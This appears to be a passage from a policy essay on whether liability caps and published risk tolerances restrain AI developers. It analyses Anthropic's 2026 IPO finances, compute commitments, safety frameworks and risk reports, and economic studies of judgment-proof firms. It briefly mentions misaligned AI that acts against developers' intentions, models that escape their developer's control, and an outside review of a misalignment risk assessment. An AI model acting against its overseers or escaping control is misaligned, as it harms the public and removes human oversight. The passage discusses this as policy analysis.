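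Anthropic is a useful test because it had to publish its finances before listing its shares. The $83 offer price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50, valuing the company at more than $2 trillion, and had eased to about $107 by midday, according to Constantin's *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026). A month earlier, the research firm New Constructs had said Anthropic might be worth as little as $144 billion. These values differ so much because they depend mainly on guesses about future profit.

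Anthropic (2026) reports that its public offering raised $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who were selling. Early reports of about $81 billion left out extra shares that the underwriters had an option to buy. Anthropic also sold $26 billion of non-voting shares to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, so it received about $117.6 billion in total before fees. It gets nothing when investors trade shares with each other, so the jump in its market value to $2 trillion gave it no more money to pay victims.

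Before the listing, Anthropic had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Mowshowitz puts the amount at $131 billion. If we use the lower figure and ignore what Anthropic has earned and spent since June, it had about $240 billion after the listing. That is about 12 times the $20 billion in damages that Trout, in 2025, was unsure Anthropic could pay. Even at the end of June, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway had more cash among non-bank companies, as Williams (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*.

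Creditors would find little else to sell. Anthropic rents most of its computing power, and Tully was surprised that it spent only $482 million on equipment and other long-lived assets in the first half of 2026. Its models are probably worth far more, but creditors might struggle to find a buyer for a model that had just helped someone start an epidemic, and the government might forbid the sale.

Book equity, the owners' stake as recorded in the accounts, is a poor guide to how much a firm could pay victims. Anthropic lost $80.7 billion on paper in the first half of 2026, although its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash. Most of the loss came from convertible notes, which are loans that lenders can exchange for shares. As Anthropic's value rose, so did the value of the shares it had promised, and it had to record the increase as a loss, which reduced its book equity. When lenders exchange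 the notes for shares, the debt disappears from the accounts. Neither change affects the cash that victims could collect.

### Who else would claim the money

Anthropic has promised to spend far more money than it has. Its purchase and lease commitments had reached $900.9 billion by 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), compared with the roughly $800 billion Mowshowitz counted in October. Almost all of this is for computing. About $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026, and Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030.

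These commitments differ from ordinary debts because the suppliers still have to provide most of the computing power, but Anthropic can't easily get out of them. Tully examined seven contracts worth $630 billion and found that 70% of the total, or $441 billion, is non-cancellable.

If a developer with these contracts failed, its suppliers could claim compensation and would normally share the remaining money with the victims. The suppliers would have to subtract from their claims what they could earn by renting the computers to someone else, which might not be much if the accident had hurt the whole industry. Suppose the developer had $240 billion and owed victims $500 billion.

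| Suppliers' claims | Victims collect | Victims get per dollar of harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | $240 billion | 48 cents |
| $220 billion | $167 billion | 33 cents |
| $441 billion | $128 billion | 26 cents |

The suppliers' claims matter less in a bigger disaster. If victims were owed $5 trillion and suppliers claimed the full $441 billion, victims would still get $221 billion of the $240 billion.

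If Anthropic became insolvent after a disaster, Google could be both a shareholder and a creditor. Anthropic has committed to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud services (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Google's shares would rank behind the victims' claims, but its claim as a supplier could rank alongside them. Google is also one of the few companies rich enough to pay for a very large disaster, but as a shareholder it would owe the victims nothing.

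The cash could also run out before victims won in court. The company's commitments average about $106 billion a year through 2030. If every customer left and the company kept paying its suppliers, $240 billion would last a little over two years. The directors would probably file for bankruptcy sooner, which would leave more for victims.

Amodei has said that Anthropic plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, so that it can meet its commitments if demand is lower than expected. This is a sensible way to prepare for a slow year, but it offers much less protection against an accident that drives customers away all at once.

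### When the market value disappears

Anthropic's $240 billion of cash accounts for about a sixth of its value at the listing price. The other $1.26 trillion is what investors would pay for its future profits. A company can turn expected profits into cash by borrowing or selling new shares, but only while investors still expect the profits.

If a developer with the same finances owed $500 billion for an accident, it would need to raise $260 billion. Investors might provide the money if they thought the developer's future profits were still worth at least that much. The value of those profits could therefore fall by up to 79% before the developer became unable to pay.

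| Damages | Money needed beyond cash | Largest affordable fall in the value of future profits |
|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | $60 billion | 95% |
| $500 billion | $260 billion | 79% |
| $1 trillion | $760 billion | 40% |
| $1.4 trillion | $1.16 trillion | 8% |

The bigger the accident, the less value the company can lose and still pay for the damage, and the more value it is likely to lose. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic tells investors a severe incident could expose it to liability, regulatory costs and a loss of customers' trust. Liability would increase what it owed, while regulatory costs and lost trust would reduce the profits it could use to pay.

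A disaster at one AI developer might also hurt its rivals. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes a warning in Anthropic's prospectus about a serious safety incident involving any company's advanced AI, including one that Anthropic's models didn't cause. A developer that needed to sell shares after a disaster might therefore find that investors had lost confidence in the whole industry.

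The lost market value still affects the company's incentives. If D had Anthropic's listing value and an epidemic would destroy all of it, the $2 billion screening would save shareholders $1.5 billion a year, which is slightly too little to justify buying it. The screening would break even at a market value of $2 trillion. D would therefore have had a financial reason to buy it if valued at Anthropic's opening share price on its first day of trading, but not at the midday price.

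The simple model therefore uses E for both what victims can collect, which matters for compensation, and what shareholders can lose, which matters for incentives. For Anthropic, the first amount may be $240 billion or less, and the second may be six times as much.

### What victims collected after two disasters

BP's shares lost more than half their value in just over two months after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Much of the fall reflected what investors expected BP to pay. BP's other oilfields kept making money, and the company sold $38 billion of assets to help cover the bill. In 2018 BP put the total cost of the disaster at about $65 billion.

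A 2015 settlement let BP spread $18.7 billion of payments over as long as 18 years. Victims of a company that survives can therefore be paid from its future profits, so cash alone can understate E. BP may also have paid more than US law required, because it agreed not to rely on a $75 million cap that in many circumstances would have limited its liability for some economic losses.

At the time of the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Japanese law put no limit on the liability of the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power, but required only 120 billion yen of insurance or similar security for the plant. Tokyo Electric's shares lost about 90% of their value within three months of the accident. The company has since paid more than 10 trillion yen in compensation, over 80 times the required security.

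Tokyo Electric could compensate the victims of the Fukushima nuclear accident only because the Japanese government set up a fund to supply the money and, in 2012, took control of the company. Tokyo Electric and other utilities are supposed to repay the fund over several decades. Although the law made the company responsible for all the damage, the victims were relying on the state's ability to pay.

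After a disaster, an AI developer's ability to pay would probably be more like Tokyo Electric's than BP's. Governments let BP go on producing oil, whereas every reactor in Japan had stopped generating by May 2012. A developer that sells little except access to its models would have few other profits if a government ordered it to withdraw them. Its customers could also switch to a rival more easily than Tokyo households could switch electricity companies at the time.

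### What the law calls a catastrophe

California's SB 53, the 2025 law on advanced AI that Trout expects to make evidence harder to hide, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come from a model that helps someone make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, commits cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control.

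The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, set a similar threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. The governor then negotiated changes that brought the act closer to California's law. The Future of Life Institute's model bill also uses a $1 billion threshold.

Anthropic has been lobbying for a federal bill with much the same threshold, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, which cites Politico. The government could block a model's release only if the model risked causing $1 billion in damage or killing or injuring more than 50 people. Independent evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would assess the developer and its models. The developer could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't affect their independence.

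Anthropic could pay far more than any of these thresholds, so by these definitions its loss curve continues well past the point where catastrophe begins. A billion dollars is less than half of 1% of its cash, and 50 deaths would cost $500 million at the $10 million per life that US regulators use. Trout's own threshold of $100 billion is also less than Anthropic's cash.

The low thresholds make sense for deciding which models to inspect, since a regulator shouldn't wait for a danger that could bankrupt a trillion-dollar company. But these thresholds are a poor guide to where liability stops working. The $5 billion hospital attack and the $50 billion blackout both cost far more than $1 billion, yet D, with $100 billion, could pay for both. If courts reliably held it responsible, it would have a strong financial reason to prevent them.

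### Three bands of catastrophic loss

For a company with Anthropic's finances, catastrophic losses fall into three bands. The table shows how much of the expected loss lies in each, using the same two power-law curves as before. A single accident can contribute to several bands. If an accident cost $2 trillion, the first $240 billion would count towards the first two rows, the next $1.26 trillion towards the third, and the last $500 billion towards the fourth.

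| Part of the loss | Range | Share with a tail index of 1 | Share with an index of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the legal threshold | Up to $1 billion | 10% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophic but payable | $1 billion to $240 billion | 54% | 15% |
| Payable only if market value holds | $240 billion to $1.5 trillion | 18% | 23% |
| Beyond the company's full market value | Over $1.5 trillion | 19% | 62% |

A disaster the size of Hurricane Katrina, which cost $125 billion, would fall in the "catastrophic but payable" band. Anthropic's cash would cover it, provided the company stayed in business and its suppliers didn't all demand compensation. A $500 billion epidemic would fall in the next band, where whether victims were paid would depend on investors' confidence.

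If a disaster cost $16 trillion, as the coronavirus pandemic did, Anthropic's cash would cover 1.5% of the losses, and its full listing value would cover only about 9%. The top band starts higher for a richer company, but no AI developer is worth $16 trillion.

The choice between cash and market value matters most if the tail is moderately heavy. With a tail index of 1, the missing share of the expected loss is 37% if E is cash ($240 billion) and 19% if E is market value ($1.5 trillion). With a heavier tail, at an index of 0.5, the shares are 85% and 62%, so the cap matters even if investors never lose confidence. With an index of 2, the missing share is at most 0.2% either way.

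Anthropic is spending quickly, so both measures of E could fall before any accident. If its profits don't grow enough to pay for its computing contracts, its cash will shrink while its models become more capable. Williams thinks the company could struggle to meet its commitments if its revenue grows more slowly. That slowdown would also reduce its market value.

### Parents, subsidiaries and small developers

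A developer with another large business can pay more than its AI work alone would allow. Alphabet, which owns Google, made more than $100 billion of operating profit in 2024, mostly from advertising. If an AI accident left that business intact, victims could collect from its profits for years, as victims of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill did from BP's.

They could do so only if the company that owed the damages also owned the profits. A rich parent could put its AI research in a subsidiary with $5 billion of assets. Unless courts pierced the corporate veil or a statute made the parent liable, victims could collect only the $5 billion. The missing share would then be 74% at an index of 1 and 98% at 0.5. The parent's share price might still suffer, so the parent would have some reason to keep the subsidiary careful.

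Only small developers have a loss curve that can stop near the legal threshold for catastrophe. If a start-up can pay at most $1 billion, other people bear $49 billion of the cost of a $50 billion blackout. At an index of 1, the missing share is 90%.

The problem is greater for a small company that publishes an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. The possible harm depends on what the model can do and how many people use it, not on how much money its developer has. Many users never pay the developer, so its assets may stay small while the model spreads. If the developer later discovers a danger, it can stop distributing the model but can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

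### Companies for AI agents

Liability could stop at a much smaller amount if AI agents had their own companies. *How to Count AIs* proposes the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold money and computing power, sign contracts, and be sued. One AI would manage it using a secure digital certificate, and could give other AIs limited permission to act for the company.

The main purpose of A-corps is to identify who did what. An agent can copy itself, work with agents from several developers and then disappear, which could leave victims with nobody to sue. Each A-corp would need identifiable human owners, so victims could trace its actions to them. The owners could be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

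The proposal also relies on the A-corp's assets to keep its AIs careful. AIs need money and computing power for almost any goal, so they would have a reason to avoid losing those assets in court, even if they didn't care about the law. D has the same incentive, and in both cases it stops growing once damages exceed the assets available to pay them.

Suppose an A-corp has $1 million and a 1% chance each year of shutting down a hospital network, which would cause $5 billion in harm. Eliminating the risk would be worth $50 million a year to society but only $10,000 to the A-corp. The owners' liability for carelessness would help, but few people could pay $5 billion.

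*How to Count AIs* expects competition to help, because badly run A-corps would waste their assets and fail. That should work when mistakes are frequent. But an A-corp with a 1% yearly chance of disaster would go a century on average before having one, so it could outcompete more careful rivals for decades.

Owners could also use A-corps to protect their money. Someone with $1 billion of AI agents could divide them among 1,000 A-corps with $1 million each. If one caused the hospital attack and the owner hadn't been careless, victims could collect $1 million instead of $1 billion.

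Compulsory insurance would be more useful here than for D, because insurers could plausibly cover a $5 billion accident. A fair premium for the agent in the example would be $50 million a year, which its A-corp couldn't afford. Its AIs would have to make the agent much safer or stop using it.

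## Whose losses developers' stated tolerances count

California and New York define catastrophe by harm to the public. The largest AI developers also publish rules, usually called safety frameworks, for deciding when a model is too dangerous to train or release. These rules concern harm to the public too, but the main ones set no maximum yearly probability, so D's analysts couldn't use them to draw a tolerance curve. When the same companies write for investors, they describe these dangers as costs to themselves.

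### What the frameworks limit

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July covers the most severe harms, such as threats to humanity's existence. Anthropic addresses state-law thresholds in separate documents. The policy's own thresholds are based on what a model might be able to do, such as replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new biological weapon, with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. Anthropic thinks the developer of such a model should make a strong argument that attackers won't become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe.

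Much depends on what counts as a significant increase in risk. Suppose the yearly chance of a $5 trillion epidemic is 0.1% without D's model and 0.11% with it. D could call that increase insignificant, although it adds $500 million a year to the expected harm.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities that could lead to such harm. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the April 2025 framework the foundation of its approach.

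OpenAI's dollar figure would suit D better than California's $1 billion. D can pay for the first $100 billion of any accident, so liability already gives it a reason to prevent smaller ones. That reason stops growing at $100 billion, and OpenAI's definition starts not far above that. However, Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that the framework applies only to specific, measurable dangers that OpenAI has named. A disaster that OpenAI hadn't named wouldn't count towards any limit.

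The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* similarly define "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, must write their own rules for accepting risk. For each large-scale risk, they normally have to define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, explain which tiers are acceptable, and allow a safety margin. They agree not to go ahead with a model unless they judge its risks acceptable. They must also estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, but can do so in words.

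| Document | Unit of harm | Maximum probability | Who bears the harm | Who applies the limit | How rivals matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Capabilities that could lead to global catastrophe | None | People worldwide | The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy | Some promises to delay depend on what rivals have |
| OpenAI's framework | Capabilities that could lead to thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | None | The public | The chief executive or a delegate, whom the board's safety committee can overrule | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without similar ones |
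| Google DeepMind's framework | Capabilities that could lead to severe harm | None | The public | Internal governance bodies | The company said in February 2025 that its adoption of the rules may depend on other developers |
| EU code | Risk tiers, mainly based on capabilities | None | The EU's public and market | The company | Depends on the criteria each company writes |

A capability threshold sets the point at which a developer should add safeguards. A tolerance curve shows how much risk may remain afterwards, which the threshold doesn't specify.

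### Rating risk in words

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) rated four dangers. The highest rating, for new chemical and biological weapons, was "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". The other three ratings were "very low", with "but not negligible" added to two of them.

In August Anthropic raised its risk rating for misaligned AI (systems that act against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company kept one internal model unreleased but didn't slow development broadly. That may have been reasonable, but readers had no published limit to compare the new rating against and couldn't tell whether a further rise to "moderate" would oblige Anthropic to stop.

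*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that the August report defines misalignment risk as the expected catastrophic harm that Anthropic's safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic breaks this down into the probability of a problem, the harm if it occurs, and the share of that harm that safeguards miss. This is the right quantity for measuring harm to society, because it keeps growing as the possible disaster gets bigger. But Anthropic mostly rates the parts in words such as "low" and "somewhat likely", which can't be multiplied to calculate the expected harm.

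Anthropic comes closer to a number for new biological weapons. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists the steps in its August estimate:

- Each well-resourced group has a 1% to 10% chance of trying to develop such a weapon.
- Each attempt has a 1% to 10% chance of success.
- A successful weapon has a 5% to 20% chance per decade of being used, deliberately or by accident.

Multiplying these gives between one in 200,000 and one in 500 per group. Anthropic's overall range, from one in 20,000 to one in 50 per decade, is ten times higher, which would be consistent with about ten such groups. The top of that overall range is 0.2% a year, the same as the chance of D's epidemic.

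Anthropic thinks such an attack could do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19. Even if it did only as much, $16 trillion, a 0.2% yearly chance would mean $32 billion a year in expected harm. Anthropic calls its biological risk low but not negligible. Mowshowitz thinks 0.2% would be too low even without AI. The 0.2% estimate seems to cover the whole danger, not just what Anthropic's models add to it. Anthropic doesn't say how high the estimate would have to be before it changed course.

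Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues against thinking of AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. That is true, but a numerical limit is still just as useful. D's screening would cut the chance of an epidemic from 0.2% to 0.1%, and D could use a limit to judge whether that was enough.

### Weighing the benefits

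In February Anthropic concluded that its work so far passed a "societal cost-benefit test". It argued that being a leading developer lets it make safety practices cheaper, show other companies that they work, and advise governments. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic reached the same conclusion in August, though he doubts any company could judge this objectively.

The test counts everybody's losses, which is better than counting only the company's. But the public benefits depend on Anthropic staying among the leaders, so its commercial success counts in favour of taking risks. Anthropic writes that it doesn't want to preserve its position no matter what. It also expects this argument to matter more if the risks from its models rise.

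A company can also pass a test of its work as a whole while making a bad decision about one safeguard. Suppose D's work brings society $30 billion a year in benefits, while the epidemic costs an expected $10 billion. D passes by $20 billion without screening its users. Screening would cost $2 billion and reduce the expected harm by $5 billion, raising the net benefit to society to $23 billion, so D should buy it.

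### Relaxing the limit because of rivals

Anthropic used to make a stronger commitment than it does now. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), it committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept risks "below acceptable levels". According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy would have required Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put the necessary safeguards in place in time.

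Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help develop new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security that would probably have to withstand some well-resourced attackers, including states. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its current ones, which, as Mowshowitz points out, are not meant to cover attacks by nation states.

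Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no rival is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good.

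Anthropic acknowledges that it often won't know enough about other companies to tell whether either situation applies. Outsiders can't easily check a tolerance that depends on rivals' secret models.

*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI may change its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. Under its framework, OpenAI has to confirm what the rival has done, announce the change, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also has to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

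This reasoning can be sound for one company but lead to a very bad result across an industry. Suppose 80% of the criminals whom D's screening would stop could use a rival's unscreened model instead. The screening would then save society $1 billion a year instead of $5 billion, which is less than its $2 billion cost. But if all five developers screened their users, the criminals couldn't switch to an unscreened model. The industry would spend $10 billion a year and save society $25 billion. If each developer considers only the risk it adds to what the others are already doing, none of them will screen.

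Anthropic's chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy normally approve its risk reports. If the decision to go ahead relies heavily on the danger from rivals' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report, which guards against using this argument too freely.

Outside reviewers could also challenge such an argument. The policy requires an outside review if a report covers a model that has crossed the AI-research threshold and leaves out important information, or if the trust asks for one. METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section of the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but write that it removed nothing and that they didn't change their conclusions. Reviewers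 have more freedom to publish under the policy's full review process.

### What investors read

About 69,800 words of Anthropic's prospectus, roughly 30% of the document, cover risks, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026). Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, objects that the prospectus presents rogue agents, job losses and catastrophes as possible costs to Anthropic. The company also warns that opponents could use its public statements about AI risk against it in court. Nolan notes that the risk factors include both human extinction and Amodei's reputation.

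A prospectus can present safety work as a business risk. EconoTimes reports a warning that extra safety testing could affect Anthropic's competitive position. In a similar prospectus, D would present its screening as a net cost of $1.9 billion a year, however many people it protected.

Chakravorti acknowledges that a prospectus exists to warn investors, so it is the wrong place for a full account of harm to society. Chakravorti proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", that would cover people harmed by AI's failures who don't own shares. The examples, drawn from a register of 103 AI risks that Chakravorti compiled with Oxfam, include someone in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged and a Polish doctor whose skills declined through relying on AI.

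The statement would fill a gap, but the register is a poor model for its coverage of catastrophes. The register draws on investigations, court cases, news stories and technical reports, which mostly concern harm that has already happened. D could publish a complete list of its past accidents without mentioning an epidemic. To cover such disasters, it would have to estimate their chance and cost before they happened. Chakravorti also argues that costs to the public could eventually fall on shareholders. This could happen only until shareholders had lost everything they had invested.

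### One decision, two results

Suppose the epidemic is D's only risk, and D's board adopts two limits. It will accept at most a 0.3% yearly chance of a loss above $50 billion and at most a 0.15% chance of a loss above $1 trillion. The board is considering doing without the screening.

| Loss of more than | Highest chance D accepts | Chance D loses this much without screening | Chance society loses this much without screening | Chance society loses this much with screening |
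|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| $1 trillion | 0.15% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

If D skips the screening, it passes both tests when the limits apply to its own losses, because it doesn't have $1 trillion to lose, but it fails the second test when they apply to society's losses.

But D has no financial reason to keep a limit on society's losses. The board could avoid the cost of the screening by raising the second limit to 0.25%. Mowshowitz expects AI companies to change or work around a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects them to act on obvious dangers that their rules technically miss, so companies may be less or more cautious than their written limits require.

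Anthropic's recent decisions illustrate the difficulty. Mowshowitz read its October prospectus as a refusal to slow advanced AI development unilaterally. On 10 November the company told investors that it had met its policy's threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) quotes the company as basing this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

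The pause doesn't contradict the prospectus, because a company can stop releasing models and still develop them. It also fits the policy, which lets Anthropic pause whenever it thinks it should. But investors couldn't have predicted the pause from a rating of "low".

Such decisions may not show a company's real tolerance, because self-interest can also explain them. Suppose D holds back its new product for six months, giving up $500 million of profit and avoiding 0.05 percentage points of epidemic risk. If reducing that risk were D's only motive, its directors would have to value a dollar of other people's losses at 18 cents or more. But directors who cared nothing for other people would make the same choice if they expected an early release to provoke new rules that cost D more than $450 million.

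Refusing the screening would be just as ambiguous. The directors might give other people's losses a weight below 0.39, or they might count those losses in full but believe that the yearly chance of an epidemic was under 0.08%, too low for the screening to be worth its price. Outsiders could tell which was true only if D published its estimate of the risk.

### Questions to ask about a published tolerance

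- Whose losses does it count? If it counts only the company's, it sets no limit on harm beyond what the company can lose.
- Does it give a probability, and over what period? A 0.1% chance for each model becomes about 1% a year if the company releases ten.
- Does it apply before or after safeguards? A capability threshold shows when a company will start to act, but not how much risk it will accept once it has acted.
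- Does it get stricter as the harm grows? If the only limit is on "severe harm", a $200 billion accident counts as much as a $20 trillion one.
- Does it apply to each major decision, or only to the company's work as a whole?
- Does it cover all the risk from the company's models, or only what they add to the risk from rivals' models?
- Who can relax it, and would they make money by doing so? A limit that executives can change the week before a release is closer to a forecast than a promise.
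- What has the company given up to stay within it? A limit that has never delayed a product or cost any money might be working well, or it might be too loose to matter.

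## Whether firms with capped liability take more risk

A company's written limits may not show how it behaves when safety costs money. Economists have tested the judgment-proof argument by finding cases where a law or a court changed how much some firms could lose, then comparing those firms' behavior with that of other firms. Outside banking, the best of these studies find that firms take more care when they have more to lose. The results for banks conflict, and none of the studies involves AI.

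### Texas makes oil producers post bonds

An oil well that isn't plugged when it stops producing may leak brine and methane. A Texas producer that went bankrupt before plugging its wells could leave the job to the state, and wells left this way are called orphan wells. In 2001 the state passed a law requiring every producer to post a bond, typically an insurer's promise to pay if the producer doesn't.

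Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, took advantage of the law's staggered start. Texas producers renew their licences once a year, in a month that the regulator assigns, and each had to post its bond at its first renewal from March 2002 onwards. Boomhower could therefore compare producers that already had to post a bond with others that didn't yet. The main changes were large:

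| Outcome | Change after the law |
|---|---|
| Share of producers leaving the industry in a year | Up from about 10% to about 16% while the law was taking effect |
| Orphan wells per lease, among producers that left | Down 65% |
| Violations of water-protection rules | Down 25% |
| Blowouts (uncontrolled releases from a well) per active drilling rig | Down 69% |
| Oil and gas output of the smallest 80% of producers | Down about 5% |

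Small firms accounted for most of the response. In the smallest fifth, 28% of producers left the industry in the year the law took effect, up from 17% the year before. In the largest fifth, about 7% left in each year. *Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019) also reports no meaningful shift in large drillers' violations. The theory predicts this, because a bond changes little for a firm that would have had to pay anyway.

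Some of the improvement came from careless firms leaving the market rather than becoming more careful. According to the American Economic Association, the drillers with the worst environmental records left, and larger firms with better records took over much of the production.

The evidence is strongest for exits and orphan wells. Boomhower found similar effects on both when using producers in neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison group, so a national shock is an unlikely explanation. The evidence on blowouts is weaker because the figures cover the whole state and don't show which firms improved. They also measure the change from June 2001, when the law passed, although nobody had to post a bond under it until the following March. Blowouts fell by 51% relative to Louisiana, but the margin of error means the fall could be anywhere from roughly 5% to 97%.

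The bonds were also small, only $25,000 for a producer with ten wells or fewer (McFarland, *RRC Sunset Review Part III*). The bonds could still change drillers' behaviour because insurers priced them partly on safety records, so a bad record could make a bond unaffordable. This supports Trout's view that an insurer can improve a firm's conduct without covering all the harm the firm might cause.

But small bonds leave the public with much of the bill. *Managing Environmental Liability*, a study of 13 states, found that bonds in 11 of them were too small to cover the average cost of plugging an orphan well. In 2025, Texas taxpayers were still paying for wells that bankrupt firms had left behind, according to Marketplace's *Texas bill aims to prevent more orphan wells that spew methane* (2025).

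### A court ruling protects parent companies

The Texas firms were mostly tiny, but a change in US pollution law affected subsidiaries of much larger companies. The Superfund law of 1980 makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, which costs an average of $43 million per site on the government's priority list. If a subsidiary can't pay, the government may try to collect from its parent.

Until 1998, federal appeals courts disagreed about when the government could make a parent company pay to clean up a subsidiary's pollution. In seven of eleven regions, a parent might owe the money because it controlled the subsidiary or had the power to control it. In the other four, the government had to pierce the corporate veil. The Supreme Court then ruled in *United States v. Bestfoods* that a parent was liable only if the veil could be pierced or the parent had itself run the polluting plant. The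 ruling gave parents in the seven regions protection that parents in the other four already had.

Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in the two groups of regions from 1994 to 2003. They mainly compared plants that had the same parent or used the same chemicals. After the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection released 5% to 9% more toxic chemicals into the ground than the comparison plants. They also became at least 15% less likely to modify their production processes to reduce pollution. Output and employment didn't measurably change, so the extra pollution seems to have come from less care rather than more production.

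Two further results make the cap a convincing explanation. Pollution rose among subsidiaries that were slow to pay their bills, but not reliably among those that paid more promptly. A parent's protection matters only if its subsidiary can't pay, so the effect should appear among the slow payers. Plants in the same regions that had no parent company didn't pollute more, which suggests nothing else about those regions was responsible.

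The increase was about 17% for subsidiaries of listed companies. It was also concentrated in companies whose executives' pay, like an option, rose in value when the share price became more volatile. Investors seem to have noticed the benefit, since shares in the more exposed parents gained roughly 1% relative to the others around the Supreme Court hearing, though they didn't move when the court announced its decision.

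The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. About 85% of the observations show no ground pollution, and percentage changes are awkward to calculate when most of the numbers are zero. Plants also report their own emissions, and the study measures pounds of chemicals rather than harm to people. Akey and Appel urge caution about the split between slow and prompt payers, because within those groups the plants whose parents gained protection differed in several ways from the comparison plants.

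Pollution rose even though another federal law already regulated how working plants disposed of waste. This gives reason to doubt that direct rules make liability unnecessary, although pollution might have risen more without those rules.

### Moving dangerous work into small firms

If courts hold rich companies liable, those companies may hand their dangerous work to poorer ones. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) studied hazards such as workplace exposures that cause disease many years later, in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*. A small firm can do the dangerous work, pay its profits to its owners and close before anybody falls ill. Ringleb and Wiggins linked changes in liability law in the early 1970s to more small corporations entering risky sectors, and concluded that companies might be splitting off hazardous tasks on a significant scale.

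However, the number of new firms doesn't show why they entered. Stricter liability raises costs and prices across an industry, which can make room for new competitors even if all of them can pay for the harm they do. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* also casts doubt on the finding. It compared toxic releases across US states as they adopted their own versions of the Superfund law, and found that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes but that their number hadn't necessarily grown. Strict liability appeared to make releases rarer and less severe only when the analysis allowed for the possibility that pollution affects which laws a state adopts.

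A newer study, *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026), tracks sales of US oil and gas wells instead of counting firms. Low-earning wells are especially likely to be sold to low-earning companies. After a sale, these wells produce about as much as similar wells but are less likely to be plugged. Even if some buyers are better at running old wells, that wouldn't explain why they plug fewer of them. The pattern fits Ringleb and Wiggins's suspicion, although wells that are sold may differ from the rest in ways the data don't capture.

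### Bank shareholders who owed more than they invested

Shareholders in most US banks once had double liability. If a bank failed, the owner of a share with a face value of $100 could lose the share and owe up to another $100. Some states allowed ordinary limited liability for shareholders in the banks they regulated, so researchers can compare how much risk banks took under the two rules. Most states abandoned double liability after 1933.

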